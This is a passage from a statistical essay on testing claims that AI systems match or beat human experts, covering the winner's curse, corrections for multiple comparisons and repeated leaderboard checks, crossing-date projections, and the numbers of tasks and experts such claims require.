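One objection to shrinkage is that it penalizes a model that really is much better than the others. In the ten-model example, an observed score of 84% would shrink to 73.9%, erasing most of a 14-point lead. The model's developer could fairly complain that the formula assumes breakthroughs almost never happen, because if true scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, a true score of 80% is already five standard deviations above the average.

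In *Invidious Comparisons*, Gu and Koenker (2020) also learn from the whole table, but they estimate the shape of the distribution of true scores from the data instead of assuming a normal curve. If that distribution has a long upper tail or a separate group of high scorers, a high score shrinks less. Suppose one model in 20 is a breakthrough. True scores average 80% among the breakthroughs and 70% among the rest, with a standard deviation of 2 points in each group. The score of 84% then shrinks only to 80.8%, because that model is very probably a breakthrough. The score of 76% still shrinks to 72.3%.

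It is hard to know that breakthroughs are one in 20. Gu and Koenker's method needs many entries to estimate this rate, and a table of ten models contains almost no information about it. The record of past jumps on many benchmarks would give a better estimate.

Gu and Koenker focus on choosing the best entries, and they are pessimistic about it. When the noise is as large as the true differences and both follow normal curves, 53% of the entries selected for the top tenth don't belong there, even with an ideal rule that knows the exact distribution of true scores. When the variance of the true scores is five times that of the noise, the figure is still 30%, though most of these errors are close to the threshold. In the ten-model example the noise is larger than the true differences, so choosing the best would be harder still.

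Andrews and colleagues object to relying on any assumed distribution of true scores. Shrinkage is right on average over many models, but it can be badly wrong about the one in the headline. They take the choice of winner as given and look for an estimate and an interval that are valid whatever the true scores are.

The conditional method accounts for the fact that the winner must have outscored the runner-up. It treats the winning score as a draw from a normal curve with everything below the runner-up's score cut off, then finds the true score that would make the observed score the median of what remains. If the winner has 76% with a standard error of 3.2 points and the runner-up has 70%, the cut removes almost nothing and the estimate is 75.9%. If the runner-up has 75%, the estimate falls to 69.5%. A model well ahead of its rivals therefore keeps nearly all of its score, which largely answers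 the objection about breakthroughs.

The conditional method gives a very wide interval when the top two scores are close. With the runner-up at 75%, the conditional 95% interval would run from about 37% to 81%. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method in most cases. It combines the conditional method with a wider-than-usual interval that covers all the entries at once, and the hybrid interval can never extend beyond that wider one. In the example, with ten independent models, the hybrid interval could not go below about 65%.

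They applied these methods to a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 US sites. Only the San Jose site had a large effect, raising earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. When the government tried the same program at 12 other sites, it found no benefit. Simulations based on the trial suggested that the winner's curse would typically make the winning site's estimate about $2,000 too high. But San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. The program probably did work in San Jose, and the different results elsewhere must have had other causes, such as the San Jose program's close links with local employers. Similarly, a model's lead can remain after a correction for luck and still disappear on a different kind of task.

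*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives an interval that is valid however the models' errors are correlated, whereas the conditional and hybrid methods require the correlation to be known or estimated. Its "zoom correction" starts from intervals wide enough to cover all the models at once, then gradually stops allowing for models that are too far behind to have won by luck. In the ten-model example, the interval around the winner's 76% would be about 67% to 85%, compared with 70% to 82% without correction.

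On a small test, the zoom correction can apply in full even to a model with a large lead. When the correlation is unknown, the lower end of the interval starts to move up only when some model trails the winner by more than 36 points on a test of 200 tasks, or by more than 11.5 points on a test of 2,000. A model 14 points ahead of nine rivals would get the full correction on the smaller test and almost none on the larger one.

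*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a test that is easier to apply. For ten models, it uses ten p-values, each testing the hypothesis that a model is no better than the experts. At the 5% level, the best model passes only if its p-value is at most 0.05 times the second smallest. If the two smallest are 0.001 and 0.01, the best model fails because its p-value would have to be 0.0005 or less. A strong runner-up therefore makes it harder to show that the winner beats the experts, which is odd when both appear to beat them. In this simple form, the test also requires independent p-values, and they are not independent when every model is compared with the same expert panel.

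Which approach is best depends on what the score is for. Shrinkage suits a company choosing a model, because the company wants the best guess about each candidate and will make many such choices, provided the models in the pool are comparable. A headline about one model needs an interval that is right for that model, which favors the hybrid method or the zoom correction.

If a laboratory can get more tasks, it is simpler to test the winner again on those. The new score has no winner's curse, because it played no part in choosing the winner. Reserving half of the existing tasks for this test leaves less data for choosing the winner. In simulations of the job-training trial, Andrews and colleagues found that choosing a site from half the data reduced the average true benefit of the chosen site by about a quarter.

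## Allowing for many models, repeated looks and first crossings

When there is no real difference, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty. Twenty independent tests give at least one false alarm 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). This multiple comparisons problem arises whenever someone compares many models with the experts, or one model with experts in many fields.

GDPval, for example, covers 44 occupations. Suppose an AI were exactly as good as the professionals in all of them, and researchers ran a separate two-sided test for each. The AI would come out significantly ahead in at least one occupation 67% of the time, so the study could report that AI beats lawyers when the two were equally good. Noninferiority tests have the same weakness. If 20 models are each worse than the experts by exactly the equivalence margin, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

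### False alarms and false discoveries

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and is slightly less strict.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. It has four steps.

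1. Choose an acceptable rate *q*, such as 5%.
2. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the *k*-th smallest p-value with *kq*/*m*.
4. Find the largest *k* that passes, and declare that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

Suppose a laboratory tests whether each of ten models is better than the experts. The table shows the six smallest p-values, and the other four are above 0.2.

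| Order | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

Six models pass without correction, two with Holm's correction, and five with Benjamini-Hochberg. The five include the third model, although it misses its own threshold, because the fourth and fifth meet theirs.

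If one mistake would make a claim false, as with "An AI has now passed the experts," the researcher should control the chance of any false alarm. Controlling the false discovery rate is better for screening, as when a laboratory with hundreds of models wants to know which ones deserve an expensive trial against experts. The laboratory loses less by wasting one trial in twenty than by overlooking most of the good models.

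The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation, including the usual kind that arises when every model is compared with the same expert panel. But with a shared panel, false alarms tend to come in groups, because a panel that scores low by chance makes many models look better at once. The 5% is an average over many studies, and in an unlucky study most of the discoveries could be false.

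### The 527 forecasters

In August 2026, a pseudonymous author, Dominus, applied this procedure to ForecastBench and published the code. The analysis covered the 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions and compared each one's accuracy with that of the market price. At a 5% false discovery rate, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

Without correction, 437 were significantly worse and two were better. The correction probably increased the number of significant results because an ordinary 95% interval allows 2.5% for error on each side, while the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for the 442nd smallest p-value is 442 × 0.05 / 527, or 4.2%. When nearly every entry really is worse than the market, this looser threshold still produces few false positives.

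On the other side there were few small p-values, so the thresholds stayed strict. To pass on its own, the smallest p-value had to be below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001. The three smallest were 0.004 for Cassi's system, 0.017 for the superforecaster median and 0.035 for the next entry. Cassi's result would have passed only if about 42 other entries had p-values as low.

The number of bootstrap redraws also limited what the analysis could find. Dominus notes that with 2,000 redraws, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0005. Five or fewer winners could therefore never have passed, however good they were. This made no difference here, because 0.004 is well above that minimum. But a search for a few exceptional forecasters among hundreds needs far more redraws.

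Dominus describes the result as a comparison with the price that forecasters were shown, but the adjusted score uses the price on the due date, which was more accurate (a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843). Someone who copied the displayed price would appear to trail the market by about 0.008, so some of the 442 may have done no worse than the price they saw. Forecasters did less badly against the displayed price, but 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard still scored no higher than a forecaster who copied it.

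The finding that no forecaster beat the market is weaker than the finding that most did worse, because it means only that no entry's lead was large enough to stand out among 527 tests. Some of those leads could still be real.

### Entries that someone named beforehand

A researcher with one question does not have to correct for 526 questions that other people asked. If a hospital tests one AI against its radiologists, the p-value means the same whether or not a laboratory elsewhere is testing 500 others. Dominus therefore reports the p-values for Cassi and the superforecasters without correction. The Forecasting Research Institute had already singled out Cassi in July, and Good Judgment's reply was about the superforecasters. Correcting for two tests would give p-values of 0.008 and 0.034, both still below 0.05.

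This reasoning works well for the superforecasters because the institute recruited them in 2024 as the benchmark's human standard, before anyone knew how they would score.

It works less well for Cassi, because the institute named it for topping the leaderboard. Much of the data behind that ranking would also have been in the August test, so the test partly repeats the evidence that drew attention to Cassi. Dominus counts 90 entries whose true edge over the market could plausibly be zero. If all 90 were exactly as good as the market and their errors were independent, there would be a 30% chance that the best of them had a p-value of 0.004 or lower. A fair uncorrected test of Cassi would use only questions from rounds after the July announcement.

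### Checking the board every night

Repeatedly checking a leaderboard that updates nightly is another kind of multiple comparison, even with only one AI and one group of experts. Suppose the two are equally accurate, and someone tests the difference at the 5% level after each equal-sized batch of new data. The chance of at least one significant result is 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred. With enough tests, a false alarm becomes practically certain. ForecastBench's published table changed 121 times between early March and 11 August 2026.

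Headlines often report the first time an AI appears above the experts, even if the lead isn't statistically significant. Chance can produce such a lead even when the AI is worse. Suppose an AI's true score is one standard error below a fixed expert score on the day the board first lists it. The chance that it appears ahead that day is 16%. If people keep watching as more questions resolve, the chance that it appears ahead at some point doubles to 32%. This doubling is a standard result for random walks and holds for a deficit of any size. With ten such AIs and independent errors, the chance that at least one appears ahead at some point is 98%.

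On ForecastBench's market questions, an AI first ranked above the superforecasters on 29 June 2026. The institute waits 50 days before listing a new model, which keeps the earliest and noisiest scores off the leaderboard. The wait makes a model less likely to rank above the superforecasters by chance on its first day, but later updates can still double the probability of such a false crossing.

A laboratory that knows how many times it will check its results can use a stricter significance threshold each time. For five equally spaced checks, testing at about 1.6% each time keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. This is common in medical trials, but the organizers of a public leaderboard cannot decide how often other people will check it.

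### Rank intervals that stay valid under monitoring

In September 2026, Khosravi and Huo's *Rank Confidence Sequences* presented rank intervals that remain valid however often anyone looks at the results. To test whether an AI is better than an expert, the method uses an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and, on every task, bets a fixed fraction λ of their current money on the AI. The gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ if only the AI gets the task right and by 1 − λ if only the expert does. Otherwise it stays the same.

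If the AI is no better than the expert, these bets are fair or unfavorable, so the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most one in twenty. Reaching $20 is therefore evidence at the 5% level that the AI is better, no matter how often someone checked along the way. The best stake depends on the size of the gap, which nobody knows beforehand, so Khosravi and Huo average the money held by five gamblers who stake between 3% and 50% of it.

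In an earlier example, an AI and an expert attempted the same 250 tasks. Only the AI was right on 35 of them, and only the expert was right on 15. The five gamblers would finish with an average of about $18, just short of the $20 needed. The ordinary one-sided p-value, for a single planned look, is 0.002, while the value that allows for unlimited looks is 1/18, or 0.056. Allowing for unlimited looks can therefore make a result much less conclusive when there is only one comparison and a few hundred tasks.

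To rank a whole leaderboard, the method runs such bets on every pair of entries, in both directions. It starts with every possible ordering of the entries and discards an ordering once the bets against it average $20. An entry's rank interval consists of the ranks it has in the remaining orderings. At least 95% of the time, all the intervals contain the true ranks at every look.

Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally good models on 2,000 tasks and checked them 200 times. Ordinary simultaneous rank intervals using Holm's correction were wrong at some point in 30% or 51% of runs, depending on the test used to compare each pair of models. The new intervals were wrong at some point in 1.6% of runs. With only one look, at the end, the ordinary intervals were wrong in less than 4% of runs. When the closest models differed by 0.4 percentage points instead of being tied, the ordinary intervals were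 wrong in 5% or 12% of runs. Repeated looks therefore do the most harm when performance is tied or nearly tied, as it is when an AI has just matched the experts.

How much this protection widens the intervals depends on the amount of data. Khosravi and Huo mostly report how many pairs of models each method can separate, but those counts also determine the interval widths, because separating a pair removes one place from the interval of each model in the pair. In the simulation with nearly tied models, the new intervals were about a tenth of a place wider after 2,000 tasks.

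The extra width can be much larger early in a test. The researchers also used real results for 395 models on six benchmarks. A quarter of the way through a benchmark, the new intervals for the 20 best models were up to about 1.5 places wider than the ordinary ones. With all 395 models and about 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the new method separated 19% of the pairs of models, while the ordinary one separated 35%. The average interval was therefore about 63 places wider.

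By the halfway point the two methods were about equal, partly because the new method relies on a benchmark having a fixed number of questions, which limits how much the remaining ones can change the ranking. This helps predict the final ranking, but it doesn't help with a parity claim about new tasks, for which the questions are a sample from a much larger supply.

Even valid intervals can be wide. Halfway through MMLU, after about 7,000 questions, a top-20 model's best and worst possible ranks were 9.5 places apart on average. Halfway through WinoGrande, a test of understanding what pronouns refer to, they were almost 19 places apart, and 19 is the maximum for 20 models.

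The method needs a fixed set of models and a score for every entry on every task until that entry drops out. Public leaderboards rarely meet the first condition. For example, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records new entries on most days in September and October 2026. ForecastBench's comparison of AI with superforecasters fails the second condition because the two groups answered different questions. The method also does not work with votes between pairs of answers, though Khosravi and Huo cite a similar method that does.

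It is better suited to a planned study in which experts and a few models attempt the same tasks in random order. The researchers could stop as soon as the answer was clear, which would save money when experts charge by the hour.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

Correcting for the number of tests requires knowing how many there were. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could hide this number on Arena. Meta had 27 private variants on the leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten in the first three months of that year. Developers could see how each variant scored and publish only the one they preferred.

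Several members of the team work at Cohere, which enters models on Arena. To measure the effect, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Each identical copy's score had a standard error of about 11 points. By the same arithmetic as the winner's curse, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. That error is as large as the gap between the first and fourth companies on Arena in March 2026.

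Singh and colleagues also simulated the benefit, but their figures are inconsistent. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. If the standard errors were like those in the experiment, luck would explain less than half of either gain. The rest would come from real differences between variants, and choosing a variant that people really prefer is ordinary product development. The published score is misleading to the extent that it includes luck, or that Arena's voters want something different from the model's users.

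LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the criticism, pointing out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores differed by no more than expected from noise. That is correct, but it supports the criticism. If noise alone can separate identical models by 17 points, a developer who publishes the best of many scores is publishing some of that noise. LMArena also argues that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. Equal access would make the competition fairer, but every developer's published score would still be too high.

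The model on the leaderboard also might not have been the one that people could use. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena promised to change its policies.

Some of the rules are now better. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test and Arena will publish the score. A developer that gets a score listed shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena tested a model anonymously before its release, the score is preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive.

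Fresh votes, like fresh tasks, are free of the winner's curse, but they remove the bias completely only if Arena drops the old votes. If it combined 3,000 old votes with 1,000 new ones, about three quarters of the excess due to luck would remain. Arena doesn't state in its policy whether it keeps the old votes. It has discarded older votes at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes since the start of that month. It gave no reason in the changelog.

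Arena still lets developers test several private variants and withdraw them, and its policy doesn't require them to disclose how many they tried. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting developers to perhaps three variants at a time.

Arena has no expert entries, but the same practice could produce a false parity claim elsewhere. A laboratory could try 27 combinations of prompt and software on the 200 tasks its experts had completed, then report only the best score. If the combinations were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, that score would be about 4.6 points too high. Rank confidence sequences cannot correct for this because they cover only the entries the analyst can see.

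### How certain is a crossing date?

The crossing date is the estimated date on which AI performance passes the expert baseline. If the trend is a straight line, the time left until the crossing is the gap between AI performance and the baseline divided by the yearly improvement. An error in the baseline shifts the crossing date by the size of the error divided by the yearly improvement.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, Forecasting Research Institute, October 2025) estimated that the best AI models were improving by 0.016 Brier points a year on ForecastBench. At that rate, an error of 0.008 in the superforecasters' score moves the crossing date by six months. On market questions alone, the models were improving by 0.015 a year, and the superforecasters' score has a 95% margin of error of about 0.017 either way, which is enough to move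 the crossing date for those questions by more than a year in either direction.

The projected date also depends on the starting point. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. Closing that gap at 0.016 a year would take 15 months, until May 2026. Bastani and colleagues instead fitted a line through several models and projected November 2026. The six-month difference arises because GPT-4.5 was about 0.008 ahead of that line.

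Their projection can be compared with three others. Metaculus extended its own trend and got a date of about June 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* started from the Metaculus trend in July 2026, added nine months of progress for the extra software the best bots use, and expected parity in about six months. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab looked at technical and scientific benchmarks instead of forecasting.

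| Source | What crosses what | Date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Best models pass 2024 superforecasters, all questions | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| Bastani and colleagues | Same, dataset questions | June 2026 | November 2025 to April 2027 |
| Bastani and colleagues | Same, market questions | March 2026 | March 2025 to December 2028 |
| Metaculus | Single-prompt bots pass professional forecasters | About June 2027 | None given |
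| Astral Codex Ten | Best bots match top professionals | About January 2027 | None given |
| General-Purpose AI Policy Lab | Best models reach top human performers on technical benchmarks | October 2027 | May 2027 to March 2028 |

In the first three rows, the overall score has a later crossing date than both the dataset and market scores, even though it is their average. That would be impossible for a single series of models. It probably happened because different models were best at each type of question. OpenAI's o3 led on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions, so no single model was as good overall as the two separate trends suggest.

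These projections have held up fairly well. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, a month before the projected date. The first crossing on market questions came three months after its projected date, and the institute announced likely overall parity four months before the date projected for that. All three fall within the intervals, but the intervals are 17 to 45 months wide, so this is a weak test. The systems that reached parity also differed from the models behind the 2025 trend, which had simple prompts and no access to news, unlike Cassi's system.

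Metaculus's date is later mainly because it is for a different event. Its extrapolation is for a single bot with a simple prompt, while a team of the ten best bots nearly tied with the professionals in 2026. Claims that AI will match forecasters in 2026 and in 2027 can both be right if the first is about teams of bots and the second is about single bots.

### The Rosetta project

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab extended the Rosetta Stone, a framework that places AI models and benchmarks on a common scale of ability and difficulty. The lab added groups of people to the scale as if they were models, using human scores from published studies. It estimated that AI passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and individual domain experts in 2025. Individual experts scored 2.54 on the scale, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Committees of experts scored 2.97 and top performers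 4.53.

The strongest model in the database, GPT-5 from August 2025, scored 2.81 on the ability scale. To reach 4.53 by October 2027, models would have to gain about 0.8 a year. At that rate, the ten-month interval around that date allows for an error of only about 0.33 in either direction. The interval looks too narrow given the human data behind it. The technical benchmarks include only two scores for top performers, one from a leading player of a game about recognizing places and one from a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Using scores from two different people could have moved the date by years.

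The dates for domain experts are uncertain too. The database contains two expert scores, 81.2% and 69.7%, for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The crossing date would depend on which score is used.

The order of the human groups also depends on which benchmarks are included. The main analysis leaves out eight of the 38, mostly tests of common sense that people find easy and AI found hard. With all 38, average humans rank above domain experts. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab explains that the average humans took many of the tests that were hard for AI, while the experts took mostly scientific ones. It acknowledges the problem and is working on a version with several scales. Until then, its dates are best read as a rough order of events on technical tests.

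### A score that fell without any new forecasts

Changes in a leaderboard's scale can mislead people who use old figures to date a crossing. The superforecasters' index on ForecastBench's market questions fell from 80.3 on 9 April 2026 to 75.6 on 10 August, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024 and their adjusted score was −0.0173 on both dates.

ForecastBench calculates the index from the adjusted score *s* as

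100 × (1 − √(*s* + *C*)),

where *C* is the average squared error of the market price over all the resolved questions. As harder questions resolved, *C* rose by 37%, from 0.056 to 0.077. With the superforecasters' score unchanged, that lowered their index by 4.7 points.

The same *C* applies to everyone on a given day, so this drift cannot create a crossing between two entries on the market board, but it can badly distort comparisons across dates. Cassi's 76.6 in August is below the superforecasters' 80.3 in April, even though Cassi's adjusted score is better. The file behind the leaderboard has a larger break on 4 March 2026, when it switched from Brier scores, where lower is better, to the index, where higher is better. Analysts should use the adjusted scores to follow forecasters over time.

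### When the months matter

AI may improve so quickly that nobody needs to settle a disputed crossing. In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues noted that superforecasters' lead over AI was smaller than the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Nine months later their institute announced that AI had probably reached parity. A few months hardly matter for broad questions about the pace of progress. Nate Silver had predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while Tyler Cowen had expected one to two. None of the corrections for luck would make Silver's estimate look right.

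How long it takes to settle whether AI has overtaken human experts depends on how noisy the comparison is, as well as how fast AI improves. On ForecastBench's market questions, the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters has a standard error of about 0.012. If AI and superforecasters were exactly level today and AI improved by 0.015 a year, a one-sided test with that standard error would typically take about 16 months to show that AI was ahead. Collecting a new round of human forecasts would probably settle the question sooner than waiting for better models.

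Later progress also doesn't help someone who has already bought a particular model. A hospital that installs a diagnostic system this year needs to know whether that version matches its doctors, because a better version next year won't help the patients whom this one misdiagnoses.

A difference of a few months matters most when a decision is hard to reverse. A company that dismisses its analysts after a chance crossing may be unable to rehire them, while waiting half a year costs only their salaries. With dangerous capabilities, the greater risk is acting too late. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards once AI matches expert virologists, and a developer publishes a model's weights shortly before anyone notices the crossing. Nobody can recall those weights. The regulator should therefore plan for the early end of the interval, which in the 2025 forecasting projection was December 2025,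 eleven months before the best estimate.

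## How many tasks, experts and repeats a claim needs

Before hiring experts, a researcher can calculate how large a study must be to have a good chance of confirming a true parity claim. This chance is called the study's power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If power is much lower, the study will often fail to confirm parity even when the model matches the experts.

### Tasks

For a noninferiority test in which the AI and the experts attempt the same tasks, the number of tasks is

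*n* = (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² *σ<sub>d</sub>*² / (Δ + *g*)².

- Δ is the equivalence margin.
- *g* is the true gap, which the researcher has to guess. It is zero if the AI equals the experts and negative if it is behind.
- *z*<sub>α</sub> depends on the significance level and is 1.96 for a one-sided test at 2.5%. *z*<sub>β</sub> depends on the power and is 0.84 for 80%.
- *σ<sub>d</sub>*² is the variance, from task to task, of the AI's mark minus the experts' mark. If tasks are marked right or wrong and the two sides are equally good, it is the share of tasks that only one of them gets right, or the disagreement rate.

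The table uses a disagreement rate of 30% and a true gap of zero. Its last column is for a two-sided equivalence test, with each side at the 2.5% level.

| Margin | Tasks for noninferiority | Tasks for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 235 | 315 |
| 5 points | 940 | 1,260 |
| 2 points | 5,900 | 7,900 |

Equivalence takes about a third more tasks because bad luck in either direction can make the AI fail. To pass both tests 80% of the time, it has to pass each one 90% of the time, which raises *z*<sub>β</sub> to 1.28. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.84 to calculate how many questions it takes to show that a compressed AI model is equivalent to the original, so its counts give 60% power instead of the intended 80%. For MMLU and a 2-point margin, the count should be about 3,000 questions instead of 2,164.

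A study that guesses the true gap wrong can end up with too few tasks. If the AI is really 2 points behind the experts, showing that it is within 5 points takes about 2,600 tasks. A study with only 940 would show this 39% of the time.

The number of tasks needed depends more on the disagreement rate than on how hard the tasks are. Singh's counts are lower for GPQA's graduate-level science questions than for the easier MMLU because compressing the model changed fewer results on GPQA. An AI probably disagrees with a human expert more often than with a compressed copy of itself. If the AI and the expert each score 75% and their errors are independent, only one of them will be right on 37.5% of tasks. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian institute for veterinary epidemiology, gives 10% to 40% as the typical range of disagreement for paired data. At those rates, a 5-point margin requires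 310 to 1,260 tasks.

A prostate cancer trial provides a check on the formula. *Clinical Validation of Multiparametric Ultrasound for Detecting Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer* compares computer-aided ultrasound with MRI, using a 5-point margin and an expected disagreement rate of 10%. With these values, the formula gives a sample size of 314 patients, while the researchers' slightly more conservative method gave 350.

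Researchers who cannot guess the disagreement rate in advance can measure it partway through the study and adjust the number of tasks. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* develops this approach for medical tests. Counting the disagreements doesn't reveal which side is ahead, so researchers can't use the count to stop when the results look favorable.

Sample-size calculators for unpaired data can also mislead when adapted to paired data. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated how many tasks are needed to detect a difference between true scores of 65% and 60% when the paired results have a correlation of 0.3. The right answer is 1,028, but three of five common formulas and tools gave 515 when Kotawala multiplied their output by one minus the correlation, a natural way to adjust for pairing.

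### Experts

If individual experts' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the average of *m* experts extends about 1.96 × 20/√*m* points to each side. Estimating the average to within 10 points therefore takes about 16 experts, and estimating it to within 5 takes about 62. If the standard deviation is itself an estimate, these numbers rise to 18 and 64.

A standard deviation of 20 points in experts' scores usually reflects a good deal of luck as well as differences in skill. If each expert attempted six tasks, a standard deviation of only 10 points in skill would produce a standard deviation of about 20 points in scores.

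When a claim covers experts in general, the test has to allow for differences in skill as well as luck. If the experts divide the tasks among themselves, 80% power requires roughly

*σ*<sub>E</sub>²/*m* + *σ<sub>d</sub>*²/*n* = (Δ/2.8)²,

where *σ*<sub>E</sub> is the standard deviation of skill between experts. With a *σ*<sub>E</sub> of 10 points and a margin of 5, fewer than about 31 experts could never be enough, however many tasks they did. A balanced design would have 63 experts and 1,880 tasks, or about 30 tasks each.

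Claims about small professions need fewer experts. If only 200 people have the relevant expertise, testing 47 of them estimates the average as precisely as testing 62 people from a very large profession, because the sample covers almost a quarter of everyone the claim is about.

### Clusters and repeated runs

Clustering raises the number of tasks needed by the same factor as it raises the variance. With ten tasks per cluster and a correlation of 0.2 within clusters, the number needed rises from 940 to about 2,600. With a correlation of 0.03, it rises to 1,200.

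Even very large tests can be too small once the analysis allows for clusters of related questions. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. If the questions are treated as independent, the test was too small to reliably detect four of the nine gaps between neighboring models. Allowing for clustering by subject raised the number to six.

Repeated runs reduce the number of tasks, up to a point. Suppose that a third of the 0.30 variance in the earlier example comes from randomness in the AI's answers. Averaging five runs per task then cuts the requirement for a 5-point margin from 940 tasks to 690, but no number of runs can cut it below 630. If a new task costs no more than another run, the new task is always the better buy, since it averages out the AI's randomness as well as differences between tasks. When tasks are expensive, the most economical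 number of runs per task is

*K* = √( (cost of a new task / cost of a run) × (*V*<sub>run</sub> / *V*<sub>task</sub>) ),

where *V*<sub>run</sub> is the variance due to the AI's randomness and *V*<sub>task</sub> is the rest. In TasteVal, the test of AI research skill, a human attempt cost about 32 times as much as an AI attempt. The formula gives four runs per task if *V*<sub>run</sub> is half of *V*<sub>task</sub> and about six if they are equal. Jaffe and Sherburn used six.

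Counting model calls can make a study look much larger than it is. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) reports 115,200 calls to test whether a patient's way of speaking affects an AI's diagnosis. It correctly uses the 400 cases as its sample size and averages the three repetitions of each. Four hundred cases can be enough even for the study's 3-point margin on accuracy, because the same model diagnosing the same case twice should seldom give different answers.

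Runs are the right unit for measuring how much a system's results vary. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which studies this variation, calculated that it needed at least nine runs and used 30.

Averaging an AI's answers, unlike averaging its scores, can make it more accurate. When *AIA Forecaster* averaged ten forecasts per question, the Brier score improved from 0.118 to 0.114. A claim based on the improved score applies only to people who also run the system ten times per question and average the forecasts.

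### Keeping the leader's score honest

Organizers of a leaderboard can choose its size to limit the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues give the rule

*N* ≥ (*δ*/*ε*)²,

where *ε* is the largest average inflation of the top score that the organizers will accept. To estimate *δ*, they multiply the inflation on an existing test by the square root of its number of tasks. On the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the estimated inflation for first place was 1.12 points, which makes *δ* about 25. Keeping the inflation below 2 points would take 158 tasks, below 1 point 631, and below half a point 2,522.

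The rule assumes that the set of models stays the same. Comparing models that are closer in ability takes more tasks. In the earlier example of ten equally good models with errors correlated at 0.5, keeping the inflation below 1 point would take about 2,500 tasks.

### The sample behind each headline

The next table assumes independent tasks, one AI run per task, a 30% disagreement rate, and a 10-point standard deviation of skill. It uses a one-sided 2.5% significance level, except in the last row, which corrects for all the pairwise comparisons among ten entries. The first two rows assume that the AI's true performance equals the experts', and the other rows assume that it is 5 points ahead of its closest competitor's.

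| Headline | What the data must show | Tasks, if the claim covers only the experts tested | Sample, if it covers experts in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Approaches experts" | AI less than 10 points worse | 235 | 16 experts, 470 tasks |
| "Matches experts" | AI less than 5 points worse | 940 | 63 experts, 1,880 tasks |
| "Beats the average expert" | AI better than the experts' average | 930 | 63 experts, 1,870 tasks |
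| "Beats the best experts" | AI better than the top tenth of experts | 930 new tasks | At least 200 candidates, then the top 20 on 1,270 new tasks |
| "Ranks first" | AI better than each of nine other entries | 2,000 | 135 experts, 4,000 tasks if an expert panel is second |

Showing that an AI "approaches" experts takes relatively few tasks only if the AI has in fact caught up. If it is 5 points behind, as the word suggests, showing that it is within 10 points takes about 930 tasks.

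To find the best experts, researchers need to hold a qualifying round and then test the finalists on new tasks, since some candidates will qualify by luck. The figure of 20 finalists assumes that the qualifying round picks the top tenth perfectly. A real qualifying round would let in some weaker experts, so the finalists would vary more in skill and be easier for the AI to beat.

The last row assumes an optimistically large lead. With a lead of 2 points, which is still larger than the margin of most new records on SWE-bench Verified, a claim to rank first would need about 12,600 tasks.

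Few benchmarks have enough tasks to support the stronger headlines. Rearranged, the formula gives the smallest margin that a test can support with 80% power at the same disagreement rate, 2.8 × √(0.3/*n*). That margin is 22 points for 50 tasks, 10 for 220 and 7 for 500. OpenAI's GDPval, with 220 public tasks, can support a slightly smaller margin because judges compare the work directly. If 20% of comparisons are ties and each counts as half a win, it could show that an equally good AI scores no more than about 8 points below the 50% that marks equality.

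### The persuasion study

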